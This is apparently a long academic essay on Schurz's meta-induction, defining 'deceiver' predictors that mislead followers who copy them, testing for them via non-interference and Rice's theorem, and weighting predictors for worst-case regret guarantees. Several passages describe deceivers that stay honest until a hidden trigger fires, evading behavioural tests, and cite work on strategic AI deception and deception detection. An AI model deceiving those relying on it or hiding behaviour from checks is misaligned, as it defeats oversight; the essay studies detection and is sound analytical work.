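The randomised test is still behavioural because it uses only forecasts, scores and the follower's own choices, but it widens the record to situations that the follower would not otherwise have produced. Two predictors that behave alike throughout that record get the same verdict, however different their rules are. For example, a deceiver might be honest until the follower has copied it 20 times in a row. If a fair coin decides whether the follower copies it in each of 186 rounds, the chance of such a run is less than 1 in 10,000. The predictor would almost certainly pass, although anyone who could read its rule would see the condition.

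## Defining a deceiver by the algorithm it uses

An algorithmic definition classifies a predictor by the rule behind its forecasts, whether or not the rule has done any harm yet. The predictor that stays honest until the follower has copied it 20 times in a row would therefore be a deceiver from the start. But a predictor's "rule" may mean its function, its procedure or its aim, and whether it counts as a deceiver can depend on which is meant.

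### Function, procedure and aim

A predictor's extension is the function from its inputs to its forecasts. Suppose the predictor receives the public history h, which contains all past events, forecasts and scores, and a bit c, which is 1 if the follower is about to copy the predictor and 0 otherwise. The function gives a forecast R(h, c) for every combination of h and c, including those that never come up.

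The procedure is the series of steps that computes the function, and it can differ where the function doesn't, as with the two ushers.

A procedure's aim is what it is for. Low-ranking male Kitui monkeys sometimes give a leopard alarm when a strange male tries to join their group. The others flee into the trees, and the stranger doesn't get in. A monkey that mistakes a bush for a leopard may make the same call, but Krstić (2023), in *A Functional Analysis of Human Deception*, counts only the first case as deception, because only then is the call's purpose to mislead. Krstić calls this purpose a "function", as when biologists say that the function of the heart is to beat.

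### A formal definition

Paul Thorn's program for Schurz's simulations can look up the next event, so the deceivers in it can err exactly when the follower copies them. Predictors that can't look up the event must first form an opinion about it, so a general definition of a deceiver must include that opinion.

Let g(h) be the predictor's best guess, meaning the forecast that it expects to score highest after the history h. The predictor is a deceiver if, for at least one possible history,

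R(h, 0) = g(h), but R(h, 1) has a lower expected score than g(h).

The expected score is the predictor's own estimate. Both cases have the same history, so if the forecast is worse, the only possible cause is that the follower is copying the predictor.

The only way to worsen a yes/no forecast is to report the opposite of the best guess, but a graded forecast can be distorted more mildly. Suppose the loss is the squared distance between the forecast and the outcome, and the predictor puts the chance of rain at 0.7. If it reports 0.4 when the follower copies it, its expected loss rises from 0.21 to 0.30, so it is a deceiver.

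This definition separates the two pairs that no record could separate. The events alternate 0, 1, 0, 1, and the follower uses imitate-the-best. If A is a deceiver, it can get its best guess by expecting the opposite of the last event, starting with 0. The constant A always forecasts 1. Bold marks the forecasts each A actually makes.

| Round | Event | Follower copies A? | Deceiving A, if copied | Deceiving A, if not | Constant A, if copied | Constant A, if not |
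|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | yes | **1** | 0 | **1** | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | no | 0 | **1** | 1 | **1** |
| 3 | 0 | yes | **1** | 0 | **1** | 1 |
| 4 | 1 | no | 0 | **1** | 1 | **1** |

Both have the same bold forecasts and differ only in what A would have forecast if the follower had chosen otherwise. The constant A would still have forecast 1, so it isn't a deceiver, and neither is the constant B, for the same reason.

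Computer security researchers call the condition R(h, 0) = R(h, 1) non-interference. A program satisfies it if changing a secret input never changes the public output, as long as the public inputs stay the same. Yasuoka and Terauchi (2010), in *Quantitative Information Flow*, explain that refuting non-interference takes two runs of the program. A single run shows the output for only one value of the secret.

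A follower in a prediction game sees each round with only one value of c, so the randomised test has to compare averages over many rounds. But someone who has the program can reset it and run it again with the other value of c.

Non-interference is all or nothing. Yasuoka and Terauchi compare a login program, which reveals only whether a guess at a password is right, with a program that prints the password. With four equally likely passwords, the login program reveals about 0.81 bits of information and the other reveals 2, but both violate non-interference. The formal definition of a deceiver doesn't allow for degrees either. A predictor that errs when copied after one history in a million is as much a deceiver as one that always errs when copied. One could grade deceivers by the expected number of points the follower loses because of them, but this requires a probability for every history,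 and Schurz wants to do without such assumptions.

### Branches that never run

A program may contain an instruction to deceive that has no effect. Suppose a predictor is programmed to reverse its best guess if the follower copies it and the predictor has been right in more rounds than have been played. The second condition can never be met, so the program makes the same forecasts as an honest one. Someone reading the program might call it a deceiver, but it isn't one under the formal definition, because no possible history triggers the reversal.

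A branch that could run but never does is a harder case. A weather program in a desert might reverse its forecasts for a follower after 50 days of rain in a row. Under this definition, the program is a deceiver because such a history is possible, although its followers may never lose a point. This verdict fits Schurz's worst-case standard, but someone who only wants to know whether to carry an umbrella in this desert can probably ignore it.

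Whether a branch can run may also depend on the follower. Suppose a predictor, when copied, errs only if it is at least 10 points behind the leader. Imitate-the-best never copies a predictor that is behind, but a follower that picks its favourite at random sometimes does. The predictor is a deceiver if the definition covers every combination of h and c, but not if it covers only those that can occur with imitate-the-best. In the second case, the label again depends on the follower.

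### Predictors that take the follower's choice into account

A program can read the follower's choice, c, without letting it affect the forecast. *Predicate Pairing for Program Verification* (2017) gives a security example in which a program computes the same amount from a private number by two different methods. It adds the first result to a public number and subtracts the second, which leaves the public number unchanged. A predictor might read c in every round to count how often the follower copies it and charge a fee for the copying. Its forecasts don't depend on c, so it isn't a deceiver.

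In other cases the forecast depends on c for a good reason. The honest traffic model has to allow for how the app's drivers will react, so its best guess depends on c. The definition should therefore compare R(h, 1) with g(h, 1), the best guess given that the follower is copying the predictor, and R(h, 0) with g(h, 0). With this change the traffic model counts as honest.

A predictor may also do worse when others copy it, even though it isn't withholding a better guess. For example, a forecasting service might normally run a detailed model but switch to a rough one when requests from its followers overload its computers. It still reports the best guess it has, so it isn't a deceiver. But the definition seems too lenient, because it would also clear a service that has plenty of capacity and switches to the rough model so that it has no better guess to report.

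The definition counts a flood forecaster as a deceiver if she puts the chance of a flood at 0.3 but announces 0.6 when residents rely on her, since this adds 0.09 to her expected squared loss. That may seem too strict if she does it because she thinks a missed flood is worse than a false alarm. But Artiga and Paternotte (2017), in *Deception*, argue that deception need not benefit the deceiver or harm the target, and on that view her good intentions don't keep her from being a deceiver.

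More seriously, the test misses a deceiver that never reads c but computes from the public scores when it is about to be the favourite. After any given history, its forecast is the same whether c is 0 or 1, so it passes the test even though it is wrong every time imitate-the-best copies it. To include this predictor, c has to stand for the predictor's estimate of the follower's choice, however it computes that estimate. An examiner then has to look for any calculation that amounts to predicting the favourite, which is much harder than checking one input.

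### A deceiver with bad judgement

Suppose a predictor's best guess about a yes/no event is right only 40% of the time. It reports this guess when nobody is copying it, and reports the opposite when the follower is copying it. The follower will then be right 60% of the time.

In general, if the best guess is right with probability q and the follower copies the predictor in a share f of the rounds, regardless of how good the guess is in each round, then

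gap = (1 − f) × (2q − 1).

The table gives the results for a follower that copies the predictor in half of the rounds.

| Best guess right | Success when followed | Success rate | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 80% | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| 50% | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 40% | 0.6 | 0.5 | −0.1 |

All four predictors use the same deceptive rule, but only the first two harm the follower. If the fourth predictor became honest, the follower would lose 20 points in every 100 rounds in which it copied that predictor.

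This last predictor is a deceiver if "best guess" means what it believes, but not if it means the most accurate forecast it could make with its information, because the reversed forecast is more accurate. When nobody is copying it, its forecasts are therefore worse than they could be. A predictor that checked its own record would notice that the opposite of its opinion does better and would change its opinion, so this one must be ignoring public evidence.

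Berger (2026), in *Defining Strategic AI Deception Through Generalized Propositional Attitudes*, defines deception for individual acts, so the definition can be used to ask which of a predictor's forecasts are deceptive. A deceiver must cause somebody to believe something false while believing the opposite itself. It must also act because it wants the other to have that belief and expects the act to produce it. Berger had AI systems in mind, but uses "belief" and "desire" so broadly that even a thermostat has very simple beliefs and desires.

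On this account, the incompetent predictor deceives the follower only in the 40% of followed rounds when its own opinion was right. In the other 60%, it tries to deceive and fails, because the follower ends up with a true belief. This is a sensible way to describe individual forecasts, but it means we can't tell from the predictor's rule alone whether a particular forecast deceives anyone.

### Different programs for the same function

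Three different programs could implement the deceiving A. The first computes a best guess and reverses it if c is 1. The second adds the last event, c and 1, then forecasts 1 if the sum is odd and 0 if it is even. In the opening round, it treats the last event as 1. The third looks up the forecast in a long table. All three make the same forecast in every situation, but only the first has separate steps for finding the best guess and reversing it.

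If deception required these two steps, the sum and the table would not count as deceivers. That would be odd, because a follower does equally badly against all three in every possible game. The definition would also be easy to abuse, because a programmer could remove the label by rewriting the program.

Yet the function doesn't always show whether a predictor is deceiving its follower, as a variation on the incompetent deceiver shows. Suppose a tipster's opinion is right 60% of the time and is always the opposite of the incompetent deceiver's. He reports it honestly to a follower that copies him, and publishes the opposite when nobody is copying him, to keep rivals away. He and the incompetent deceiver then make the same forecasts whether or not the follower copies them, so they have the same function. But when the follower copies them, only the tipster reports what he believes.

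If deception depends on what the predictor believes, two programs that compute the same function can differ in whether they are deceptive. To tell them apart, an examiner has to find the step at which the predictor forms its belief. A lookup table may have no such step, in which case the only beliefs to examine are those of whoever wrote it.

### Aims that the program does not reveal

A program that reverses its best guess isn't necessarily aimed at making the follower wrong. If the follower starts to act on the opposite of the predictor's forecasts, a simple reversing program keeps reversing, whereas a predictor designed to mislead starts reporting its best guess. The two behave alike until the follower changes strategy, so an examiner who wants to know the aim should look at how the predictor would respond to such a change.

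Defining a deceiver by its algorithm doesn't help when the plan needs no adjustment. Someone who knows that the events will alternate and that the follower breaks ties in favor of A could enter a program as A that always forecasts 1, because the follower will then be wrong whenever it copies A. This program would be identical to the honest constant predictor's, so only the person's reason for choosing it could make it a deceiver.

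Krstić adopts the philosopher Justin Garson's theory that a trait is for whatever it did in the past that made it spread or persist. Zebra stripes are for deterring biting flies, because that is how striped zebras came to outnumber those without stripes. Similarly, if a market kept certain always-1 programs in business because they misled followers, those programs would be for misleading, even if nobody had intended it. An identical program that somebody wrote yesterday out of laziness would not be for misleading.

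This difference doesn't matter to a follower within a single game, but it may matter in the next one, because the woman who picked "always 1" to mislead will probably pick something else when the events stop alternating.

Even an aim inside the predictor can be hard to find. A discussion of the online essay *A problem to solve before building a deception detector* addresses whether it is a category mistake to look for an algorithmic counterpart to a state such as deceiving. One reply is that some implementation must exist, as it does for recognising a good chess move, but it may have no simple description. In the extreme case, one could only point to the entire neural network.

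### How many rules fit a record

A follower usually has only the record and would have to infer the rule from it. Suppose a predictor in a yes/no game uses only the past events and the bit c. By the 21st round there are 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 possible sequences of past events, and after each one the follower either copies the predictor or doesn't. A complete table of the predictor's forecasts for that round therefore has 2,097,152 entries, and the follower sees only one of them.

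Over all 21 rounds the tables have 4,194,302 entries, of which the record contains 21. Each of the others can be 0 or 1, so 2 to the power of 4,194,281 functions fit the record perfectly. Some never react to the follower, and others react after every history. Playing longer doesn't solve this, because each new round adds one entry to the record but needs a table twice as large as the last.

Most of these functions are so irregular that describing one takes nearly as long as writing out its table, so a follower could reasonably assume that the predictor's rule is short. Unfortunately, "always forecast 1" and "reverse the best guess when copied" are both short, and so is a condition that delays the deception until the follower has copied the predictor 20 times in a row.

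Someone with a copy of the program can fill in the table by running it. At a million pairs of runs per second, checking every history of 20 events takes about a second, but checking every history of 60 events takes more than 36,000 years.

### Rice's theorem

Reading a program cannot always replace running it on every history, because no method of reading works for all programs. This follows from a theorem Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953 about properties that depend only on the function a program computes. If some programs have such a property and others lack it, no algorithm can correctly decide, for every program, whether it has the property.

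Some programs have the property that, after at least one history, their forecast depends on whether the follower is copying the predictor. The reversing program has this property, and the program that always forecasts 1 lacks it. Two programs that compute the same function either both have it or both lack it. By Rice's theorem, then, no algorithm can decide for every program whether it has the property.

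One can also see the difficulty directly. Take any computer program Q, and build a predictor that does the following in round n:

1. Run Q from the beginning for n steps.
2. If Q has finished by then and the follower is copying the predictor, forecast 0.
3. Otherwise, forecast 1.

This predictor always produces a forecast. If Q runs forever, the forecast is always 1. If Q finishes after, say, 5,000 steps, the forecast depends on the follower from round 5,000 onwards. An algorithm that could determine from the predictor's text whether its forecast ever depends on the follower could also determine whether Q ever finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do this for every program.

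The same construction works for deception itself. Suppose the predictor's best guess is 1 in every round. Then forecasting 0 when copied is worse than its best guess, so the predictor is a deceiver if and only if Q finishes.

Despite the theorem, an examiner can catch any deceiver that always produces a forecast by running it with both values of c on one history after another until the two forecasts for a history differ. If a predictor's forecast never depends on c, the examiner can in general never stop searching and declare the predictor honest.

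### Cases that an examiner can decide

Rice's theorem covers properties of the function a program computes, not properties of its text, so an examiner can easily check whether a program receives the bit c. A follower could exclude the reversing program by accepting only programs whose sole input is the past events. This rule would also exclude the harmless program that reads c to calculate its fee and a traffic model that needs c to forecast correctly. A predictor with access to its rivals' rules could still get around it by reconstructing their scores from the events and working out the favourite.

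Games of a fixed length are decidable in principle if the program always finishes, since there are only finitely many histories to try. Yasuoka and Terauchi prove that checking non-interference is coNP-complete for programs without loops whose variables are all yes/no. Two inputs that reveal a violation are easy to check, but no method can quickly rule out violations for all such programs unless P = NP. Comparing how much information two of these programs leak is #P-hard, which means it is at least as hard as counting all the solutions of a logical formula.

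A limit on memory helps more than a limit on the length of the game. Suppose a predictor sees the latest event and the bit c in each round and can store only 10 bits between rounds, so its memory has 1,024 possible states. The examiner runs two copies side by side, giving them the same events but different information about whether the follower is copying them. Security researchers call this self-composition. The two copies can be in at most 1,024² = 1,048,576 combinations of states, so even if the game never ends, the examiner can check every reachable combination to see whether the copies ever make different forecasts.

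The method also detects delayed reactions. The randomised test could miss the deceiver that waits for 20 copied rounds in a row, but this examiner will detect it because the deceiver needs only five bits to keep count.

All these checks require access to the predictor's internals, which a follower may not have. A human forecaster, for example, has no program to inspect. Even a follower who has the program must make sure that the predictor in the game is still running the version that the examiner approved.

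### A learning rule that needs its rivals' rules

Some learning rules already assume this much knowledge of the other predictors. One is the standard optimal algorithm, which Feldbacher-Escamilla discusses for yes/no games in which one predictor is always right. Like the halving algorithm, it drops every predictor that makes a mistake. The halving algorithm then goes with the majority of the rest, while the standard optimal algorithm divides them into those that forecast 0 and those that forecast 1. For each group, it calculates how many further mistakes an adversary could force on the best possible follower if only that group were left. It then forecasts with the group for which this number is higher, so that if the forecast is wrong, it drops the group that could have led to more mistakes.

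One of his examples has four predictors, F1 to F4, and F4 is always right. Both algorithms forecast 1 in a tie.

| Round | F1 | F2 | F3 | F4 | Event | Halving | Standard optimal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 (wrong) | 0 (right) |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 (wrong) | 1 (wrong) |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 (right) | 1 (right) |

In round 1, F1 and F3 predict one outcome and F2 and F4 predict the other. F1 and F3 will always agree with each other, so an adversary couldn't force the follower to make a mistake if only those two were left. F2 and F4 will disagree in round 2, so an adversary could still force a mistake if those two were left. The standard optimal algorithm therefore follows F2 and F4 in round 1 and makes one mistake in the whole game, while halving makes two.

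But no predictor has a record in round 1, so the follower can know that F1 and F3 will always agree only if it knows their algorithms or all their future forecasts. For this reason Feldbacher-Escamilla doesn't count the standard optimal algorithm as meta-inductive, although it needs no foreknowledge of the events. The calculation also treats each predictor's forecasts as a fixed list. If the predictors react to the follower, this list doesn't exist until the follower has made its choices, so the follower would have to know their forecasts for both values of c.

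## Excluding suspected deceivers or weighting all predictors

A follower may not need to identify the deceivers. It can average all the predictors' forecasts, giving more weight to predictors that have scored better so far. This method requires only their forecasts and scores, so the follower can include predictors whose rules it can't read and whose records are too short to classify them.

### Setting the weights

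Schurz's own method, attractivity weighting, starts from the follower's regret relative to each predictor. Before each round, the follower does the following:

1. It subtracts its own total score from each predictor's total and counts negative results as zero.
2. It divides each result by the sum of all the results, so that the weights add up to 1.
3. It multiplies each forecast by its predictor's weight and adds up the products.

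If no predictor is ahead of the follower, as in the first round, all predictors get equal weights.

Suppose this follower is given predictions by the deceiving pair, A and B. It has no favourite, so A and B react to its weights instead. The predictor with the larger weight is wrong and the other is right, and if the weights are equal, A is wrong. With yes/no events and simple distance as the loss, the follower's score in each round equals the weight of the predictor that is right.

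| Round | Totals before the round (A, B, follower) | Weights (A, B) | Right | Follower's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0, 0, 0 | 0.5, 0.5 | B | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0, 1, 0.5 | 0, 1 | A | 0 |
| 3 | 1, 1, 0.5 | 0.5, 0.5 | B | 0.5 |
| 4 | 1, 2, 1 | 0, 1 | A | 0 |
| 5 | 2, 2, 1 | 0.5, 0.5 | B | 0.5 |
| 6 | 2, 3, 1.5 | 0.25, 0.75 | A | 0.25 |

After 100 rounds, A and B have 50 points each and the follower has about 45. After 1,000 rounds, A and B have 500 each and the follower has about 484, while imitate-the-best would have scored nothing.

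In rounds 2 and 4 the follower ignores A until A is ahead of it again. Feldbacher-Escamilla explains why the follower has to drop predictors it has outperformed. If it simply used success rates as weights, a perfect predictor and one that is right half the time would keep weights of 2/3 and 1/3 forever, and the follower's success rate would never rise above about 0.83.

Exponential weighting reduces the weight of a weak predictor gradually. Each weight is proportional to

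e^(−η × total loss),

where the total loss is the number of points the predictor has missed so far, and η is a positive number that determines how quickly the follower shifts its weights. For two predictors and 100 rounds, a good value is about 0.235, which means that each missed point cuts a predictor's weight by 21% before the follower rescales the weights to add up to 1. When B leads A by one point, their weights are 0.56 and 0.44. Against the deceiving pair, the follower therefore scores 0.50 and 0.44 in alternate rounds and has about 47 points after 100 rounds.

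### The guarantee and why it covers deceivers

Both methods have a guarantee for every sequence of events and every finite set of predictors, provided that forecasts can take any value between 0 and 1 and the loss is convex. A loss is convex if the loss of an average forecast is never larger than the average of the individual losses. Suppose A forecasts 0, B forecasts 1 and the follower averages them to 0.5. If the event is 1, the follower's distance from it is 0.5, the same as the average distance for A and B. The follower's squared distance is 0.25, while the average squared distance for A and B is 0.5.

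For exponential weights, Ortner (2022), in *Adaptive Algorithms for Meta-Induction*, gives the bound

regret ≤ √((n/2) × ln m)

for n rounds and m predictors, where ln is the natural logarithm. With attractivity weighting the regret is at most √(m × n).

| Predictors | Rounds | Exponential: largest regret per round | Attractivity: largest regret per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100 | 0.059 | 0.141 |
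| 10 | 1,000 | 0.034 | 0.100 |
| 1,000 | 10,000 | 0.019 | 0.316 |

Exponential weighting has a much better guarantee in large pools because its regret bound depends on the logarithm of the number of predictors, which grows slowly. In the game above, its regret was 2.9 points after 100 rounds, about half the bound.

This bound requires η = √(8 × ln m / n), so the follower has to know the length of the game. If it doesn't, it can lower η as the game goes on. Chernov (2010) proves in *On Theorem 2.3 in "Prediction, Learning, and Games" by Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi* that the regret is then at most √(n × ln m), or 0.083 per round for two predictors and 100 rounds. Feldbacher-Escamilla uses a cruder method, in which the follower guesses a length and restarts with double that guess whenever the game outlasts it. His bound is several times larger. Judged by that bound, attractivity weighting has the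 better guarantee for pools of fewer than 110 predictors.

*Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023) breaks the short proof for exponential weights into steps common to many results of this kind. Let S be the sum of e^(−η × total loss) over all predictors. Every total loss starts at 0, so S starts at m, the number of predictors.

The next step connects S to the follower's losses. In each round, S shrinks by a factor equal to the weighted average of e^(−η × loss). By a standard inequality from probability theory, this factor is at most

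e^(−η × weighted average loss + η²/8).

Because the loss is convex, the follower's own loss is no larger than the weighted average loss. After n rounds, therefore,

S ≤ m × e^(−η × follower's total loss + n × η²/8).

But S can't be smaller than the best predictor's own term in the sum, e^(−η × best total loss). Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

follower's total loss − best total loss ≤ (ln m)/η + (n × η)/8,

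and the value of η above makes the right-hand side equal to √((n/2) × ln m).

The follower can predict badly in a round only if predictors with a lot of weight do too, and every such round makes S smaller. The best predictor's record limits how often this can happen.

The proof assumes only that each loss is between 0 and 1 and that the follower sets its weights from past losses. It holds however the losses arise, even if the predictors know the weights, read the follower's program, conspire with each other and choose the events. *Robust Online Learning* (2026) relies on this because the predictors it constructs change in response to earlier rounds. A and B can mislead imitate-the-best without reducing their lead, since one of them always gains the point that the other loses. Against a weighted follower, the heavier predictor loses a full point when it makes an error, while the follower loses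 only a little more than half a point.

With the squared loss, the follower does better than both deceivers. If it uses the same exponential weights as before, its forecast stays close to 0.5, so it loses only 0.25 or 0.31 points each round. After 100 rounds it has about 72 points, while A and B still have 50 each.

### Yes/no forecasts

None of this works directly if the follower has to forecast either 0 or 1, because it can't forecast an average such as 0.56. If it rounds the average, it sides with the predictor that has more weight, and A and B again make it wrong in every round.

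The scoring is also no longer convex in the required sense. According to Sterkenburg, the difference arises because a follower in a yes/no game must commit fully to one side, while a follower that makes real-valued forecasts can hedge.

Rounding still gives a weaker guarantee. In the weighted majority algorithm, which Ortner recommends because it needs no randomness, the follower forecasts whatever the predictors with more than half of the total weight forecast, and then multiplies the weight of every predictor that was wrong by a fixed factor. If this factor is 1/2, the follower's mistakes number at most

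2.41 × (best predictor's mistakes) + 3.48 × ln m.

With two predictors, one of which errs only five times, the follower makes at most 14 mistakes, however long the game lasts. But the deceiving pair, A and B, each err 50 times in 100 rounds, so the formula's upper limit on mistakes exceeds the number of rounds. A factor closer to 1 lowers the multiplier from 2.41 towards 2, but it can't go below 2 because the follower of A and B errs in all 100 rounds, twice as often as either of them.

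The follower can recover the stronger guarantee by randomising. If the weighted average is 0.56, it forecasts 1 with probability 0.56 and 0 otherwise. Its expected score then equals the average's score under the simple distance, so the earlier bounds apply to its expected regret. Against the deceiving pair, its expected score is about 47 points in 100 rounds. Its actual score will vary by chance, with a standard deviation of about 5 points, but this variation shrinks relative to the number of rounds as the game gets longer.

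The guarantee depends on what the deceivers know. Knowing the follower's algorithm and exact probabilities doesn't let them do more harm. They may also know all the follower's earlier random choices, because, according to *Tracking the Best Expert Privately* (2025), an adversary that reacts to these choices can't worsen the rate at which expected regret grows. But they must not know the current choice. In *Strategy-robust Online Learning in Contextual Pricing* (2025), the environment may adapt to everything that has happened, but it has to fix each round's rewards without seeing which expert the follower draws in that round.

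Schurz's complaint that randomising rules out deception is therefore too broad, because randomising rules out only deceivers that foresee the draw. Predictors announce their forecasts first, so the follower can wait for them before tossing its coin, and an ordinary deceiver cannot then react to the result. A clairvoyant deceiver could still make the follower wrong every time, as could a demon that picks the event after the toss. Schurz wants a guarantee for worlds that contain both.

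A substitute for real randomness can also fail. Feldbacher-Escamilla describes a follower that alternates between 1 and 0 when the average is 0.5, so that its forecasts have the right frequency over many rounds. He notes that an adversary who knows this scheme can calculate the next forecast.

In Schurz's alternative, a group of k followers divide their forecasts so that the proportion forecasting 1 is as close as possible to the weighted average. If the average is 0.44 and there are ten followers, four forecast 1 and six forecast 0. Rounding adds at most 1/(2k) to the bound on the group's average regret per round, or 0.05 for ten followers and 0.005 for a hundred. The followers don't need to keep their forecasts secret, because deceivers who know them in advance still can't make both the 1s and the 0s wrong in the same round.

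When ten followers use exponential weights against the deceiving pair, five are right in each odd round and four in each even round. They average 45 points each over 100 rounds, compared with 47 for a single follower that can forecast averages.

The guarantee covers only the group's average, and an adversary can still make one particular member wrong in every round. Schurz answers that if the members share their success, what is good for the group is good for each of them. This works for ten farmers who each decide whether to harvest before the rain and then divide the crop, but it doesn't help a patient who has to decide alone whether to have an operation. Sterkenburg considers the group an imperfect simulation of one follower that announces probabilities, and he would rather have the follower announce them directly. That is simpler when a probability is an acceptable answer, but the patient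 must either have the operation or not, so randomising may be the only option.

### Mistaken exclusion compared with mistaken trust

Wrongly excluding an honest predictor can lose the follower many more points than including one more deceiver in a weighted pool. In the earlier example, where the best predictor was right 80% of the time and the next best 70%, wrongly excluding the best one lost the follower about 100 points in every 1,000 rounds. Going from 10 to 11 predictors in a weighted pool raises the bound on total regret over 1,000 rounds from 33.9 to 34.6 points. Both bounds are worst cases, so the added deceiver may lose the follower more than 0.7 points in a particular game, but total regret still can't exceed 34.6.

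In the earlier game with an honest predictor C, which is right in 40% of rounds, the follower that avoids labelled predictors had 392 points and a regret of 598 after 1,000 rounds. Suppose a follower with exponential weights plays the same game, and A and B again err only when they have the largest weight. At least one of them is right in every round, so the better of the two has at least 500 points. With three predictors the regret is at most 23.4, so the weighted follower scores at least 476. It does better because A and B, whether or not they are deceivers, are still more informative than C.

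If C is right 70% of the time, correct labels have a small advantage. The avoiding follower might lose 14 points while it finds out about A and B, and finish with about 686. The weighted follower is guaranteed only 676, though it may well score more.

Weighting also has a drawback when all predictors are honest. With two predictors that are right 80% and 70% of the time, imitate-the-best soon settles on the better one and loses about 2 points. Exponential weights tuned for 1,000 rounds lose about 9, because the follower keeps some weight on the weaker predictor for several hundred rounds. Ortner points out that many methods with worst-case guarantees share this weakness when the losses are independent random draws, and that researchers have developed methods that adapt to both easy and hard games.

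The worst-case bound is weak in a short game. With two predictors and 20 rounds, it allows a regret of 2.6 points, or 0.13 per round. A follower with good independent evidence that a predictor is deceptive, such as a copy of its program, would do better to exclude that predictor from the start.

The follower can combine the two approaches by running the avoiding follower separately and weighting its forecasts alongside those of the other predictors. In the game with A, B and C, this raises the bound over 1,000 rounds from 23.4 to 26.3 points, but it also gives the follower a guarantee relative to its own labelling method. The avoiding follower's weight will grow if the labels are good and shrink if they are bad. A false label then does far less harm, because the predictor that the avoiding follower excludes keeps its own place in the pool.

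### Pools that keep growing

The guarantee assumes a fixed, finite pool of predictors. Eckhart Arnold objected that it fails for infinitely many, and Sterkenburg argued that Schurz needs a notion of optimality that handles an expanding pool. The second objection is more pressing if deceivers can return under new names, a tactic that is enough to defeat a follower that relies on labels.

Schurz first replies that people have limited minds and can consider only finitely many methods. This doesn't answer Sterkenburg, since a pool can be finite at every moment and still keep growing. In *Metainduction over Unboundedly Many Prediction Methods* (2022), Schurz therefore extends the guarantee to pools that grow less than exponentially with time. Because the follower gives new predictors credit for the rounds they missed, the bound keeps its form, with the current number of predictors in place of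 m.

The regret per round then depends on √(ln m / n). If one new deceiver arrives in every round, there are 10,000 after 10,000 rounds, and this quantity is 0.03 and still falling. A deceiver therefore gains little by changing its name once per round. If the pool doubles in every round, the quantity stays at about 0.83 and the guarantee is uninformative.

A yes/no game of ten rounds, which has 1,024 possible sequences of forecasts, illustrates the reason for this limit. If the pool contains a predictor for each sequence, one of them will be right in all ten rounds whatever happens, but the follower can't know which. When the events are tosses of a fair coin, the follower can expect 5 points and a regret of 5. An adversary that could enter all 1,024 predictors could cause this regret even if none of them reacted to the follower.

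For infinite pools, Schurz groups predictors that make the same forecasts into one class, and proves optimality if the number of classes grows less than linearly with time. Infinitely many copies of one deceiver therefore do no more harm than a single copy. The restriction on growth is still substantial, and Bakshi still lists expanding pools among the serious challenges to the first step of Schurz's argument.

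### Forecasts that the predictors never made

A follower can have low regret even when its predictors knew enough for it to score much better. Suppose A and B always know the right answer but give a wrong one whenever they have any weight. Exponential weights always gives both some weight, so A, B and the follower all score zero. The follower's regret is then zero and the guarantee holds, although either predictor could have been right in every round.

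One could instead compare the follower with what the predictors believed. *Online Prediction with Selfish Experts* (Roughgarden and Schrijvers, 2017) studies predictors that misreport their beliefs to gain influence over the follower. It proves that when the loss is the simple distance, no algorithm, even a randomized one, can make regret per round vanish against such predictors. The guarantee for weighted averages still holds, because it concerns the forecasts that predictors announce. Those forecasts may be worse than the predictors' beliefs, since the simple distance rewards exaggeration.

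Better incentives can help with predictors of this kind. *No-Regret and Incentive-Compatible Online Learning* (Freeman, Pennock and colleagues, 2020) adapts betting schemes so that honesty is the best strategy for predictors who care only about their influence in the next round, while the follower still has vanishing regret. Its methods had about as much regret on forecasting data from the website FiveThirtyEight as the classic ones, which don't reward honesty. *No-Regret Online Prediction with Strategic Experts* (Sadeghi and Fazel, 2023) extends the problem to followers that pick several predictors at a time and measures regret against the true beliefs of the best group. But A and B give up influence whenever they have it, so a scheme that rewards honesty with influence gives them no reason to change.

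A second comparison accounts for how the predictors would have reacted to a different follower. Ordinary regret compares the follower's score with A's actual score, but A would have behaved differently if the follower had copied it throughout. Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012), in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*, describe the ordinary comparison as a peculiar situation in which the adversary reacts to the player's original choices while the player secretly makes others. They propose policy regret, which is the score the player would have had by sticking to the best single choice from the start, with the adversary reacting to that choice, minus the player's actual score.

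On the deceiving pair, ordinary regret and policy regret have opposite signs. The follower with exponential weights has 47 points after 100 rounds. Its ordinary regret is 3, measured against a benchmark of 50 points, but it could not have reached 50 by copying either predictor. If it had always copied A, A would always have been wrong, and the same is true of B. Copying either one throughout would have earned 0 points, so the follower's policy regret is −47.

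The opposite can happen when predictors respond well to being followed. Suppose every event has the value 1, and two forecasters both work harder after a round in which the follower supported A. The follower supports A if A has the largest weight or, when the weights are equal, comes first in the tie-breaking order.

| | A forecasts | B forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| After a round in which the follower supported A | 0.8 | 0.9 |
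| After any other round, and in round 1 | 0.3 | 0.4 |

B scores 0.1 more than A in every round, so exponential weights shift towards B. After 1,000 rounds the follower has about 391 points and an ordinary regret of only 9. A follower that always copied A would have had about 800 points, but its ordinary regret would have been 100 because B would have scored 900 in that game. *Policy Regret in Repeated Games* (2018) proves that this conflict can be unavoidable, because against some adversaries low regret of one kind brings high regret of the other.

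No follower can guarantee low policy regret against every adversary. In the proof by Arora and colleagues, if the player's first choice is a certain option, the adversary makes every option lose a full point in every later round. Otherwise, no option ever loses any points. A player that picks this option first with probability 1/2 can expect to lose about 500 points over 1,000 rounds, all of which it could have avoided by starting with another option and keeping to it. Its ordinary regret is zero, because all the options do equally badly after the first round. Seeing the other options' scores wouldn't help, because the first choice has already determined all later losses.

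A guarantee is possible if the adversary reacts only to the player's most recent choices. Arora and colleagues have the player keep each choice for a block of rounds and then learn only from the block's average score. Scores at the start of a block may still depend on choices from earlier blocks, but later scores show how the chosen option performs when the player sticks to it.

For two predictors that remember the follower's last five choices, a standard learning method applied in blocks of 200 rounds limits policy regret to about 0.07 points per round over a million rounds. Exponential weights limit ordinary regret to 0.0006 over the same period. Policy regret is much harder to reduce partly because the follower has to follow a predictor to learn how it behaves when followed. The other predictors' scores are enough to compute a weighted average, but they don't show what those predictors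 would have forecast as the favourite.

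## Choosing between the two definitions

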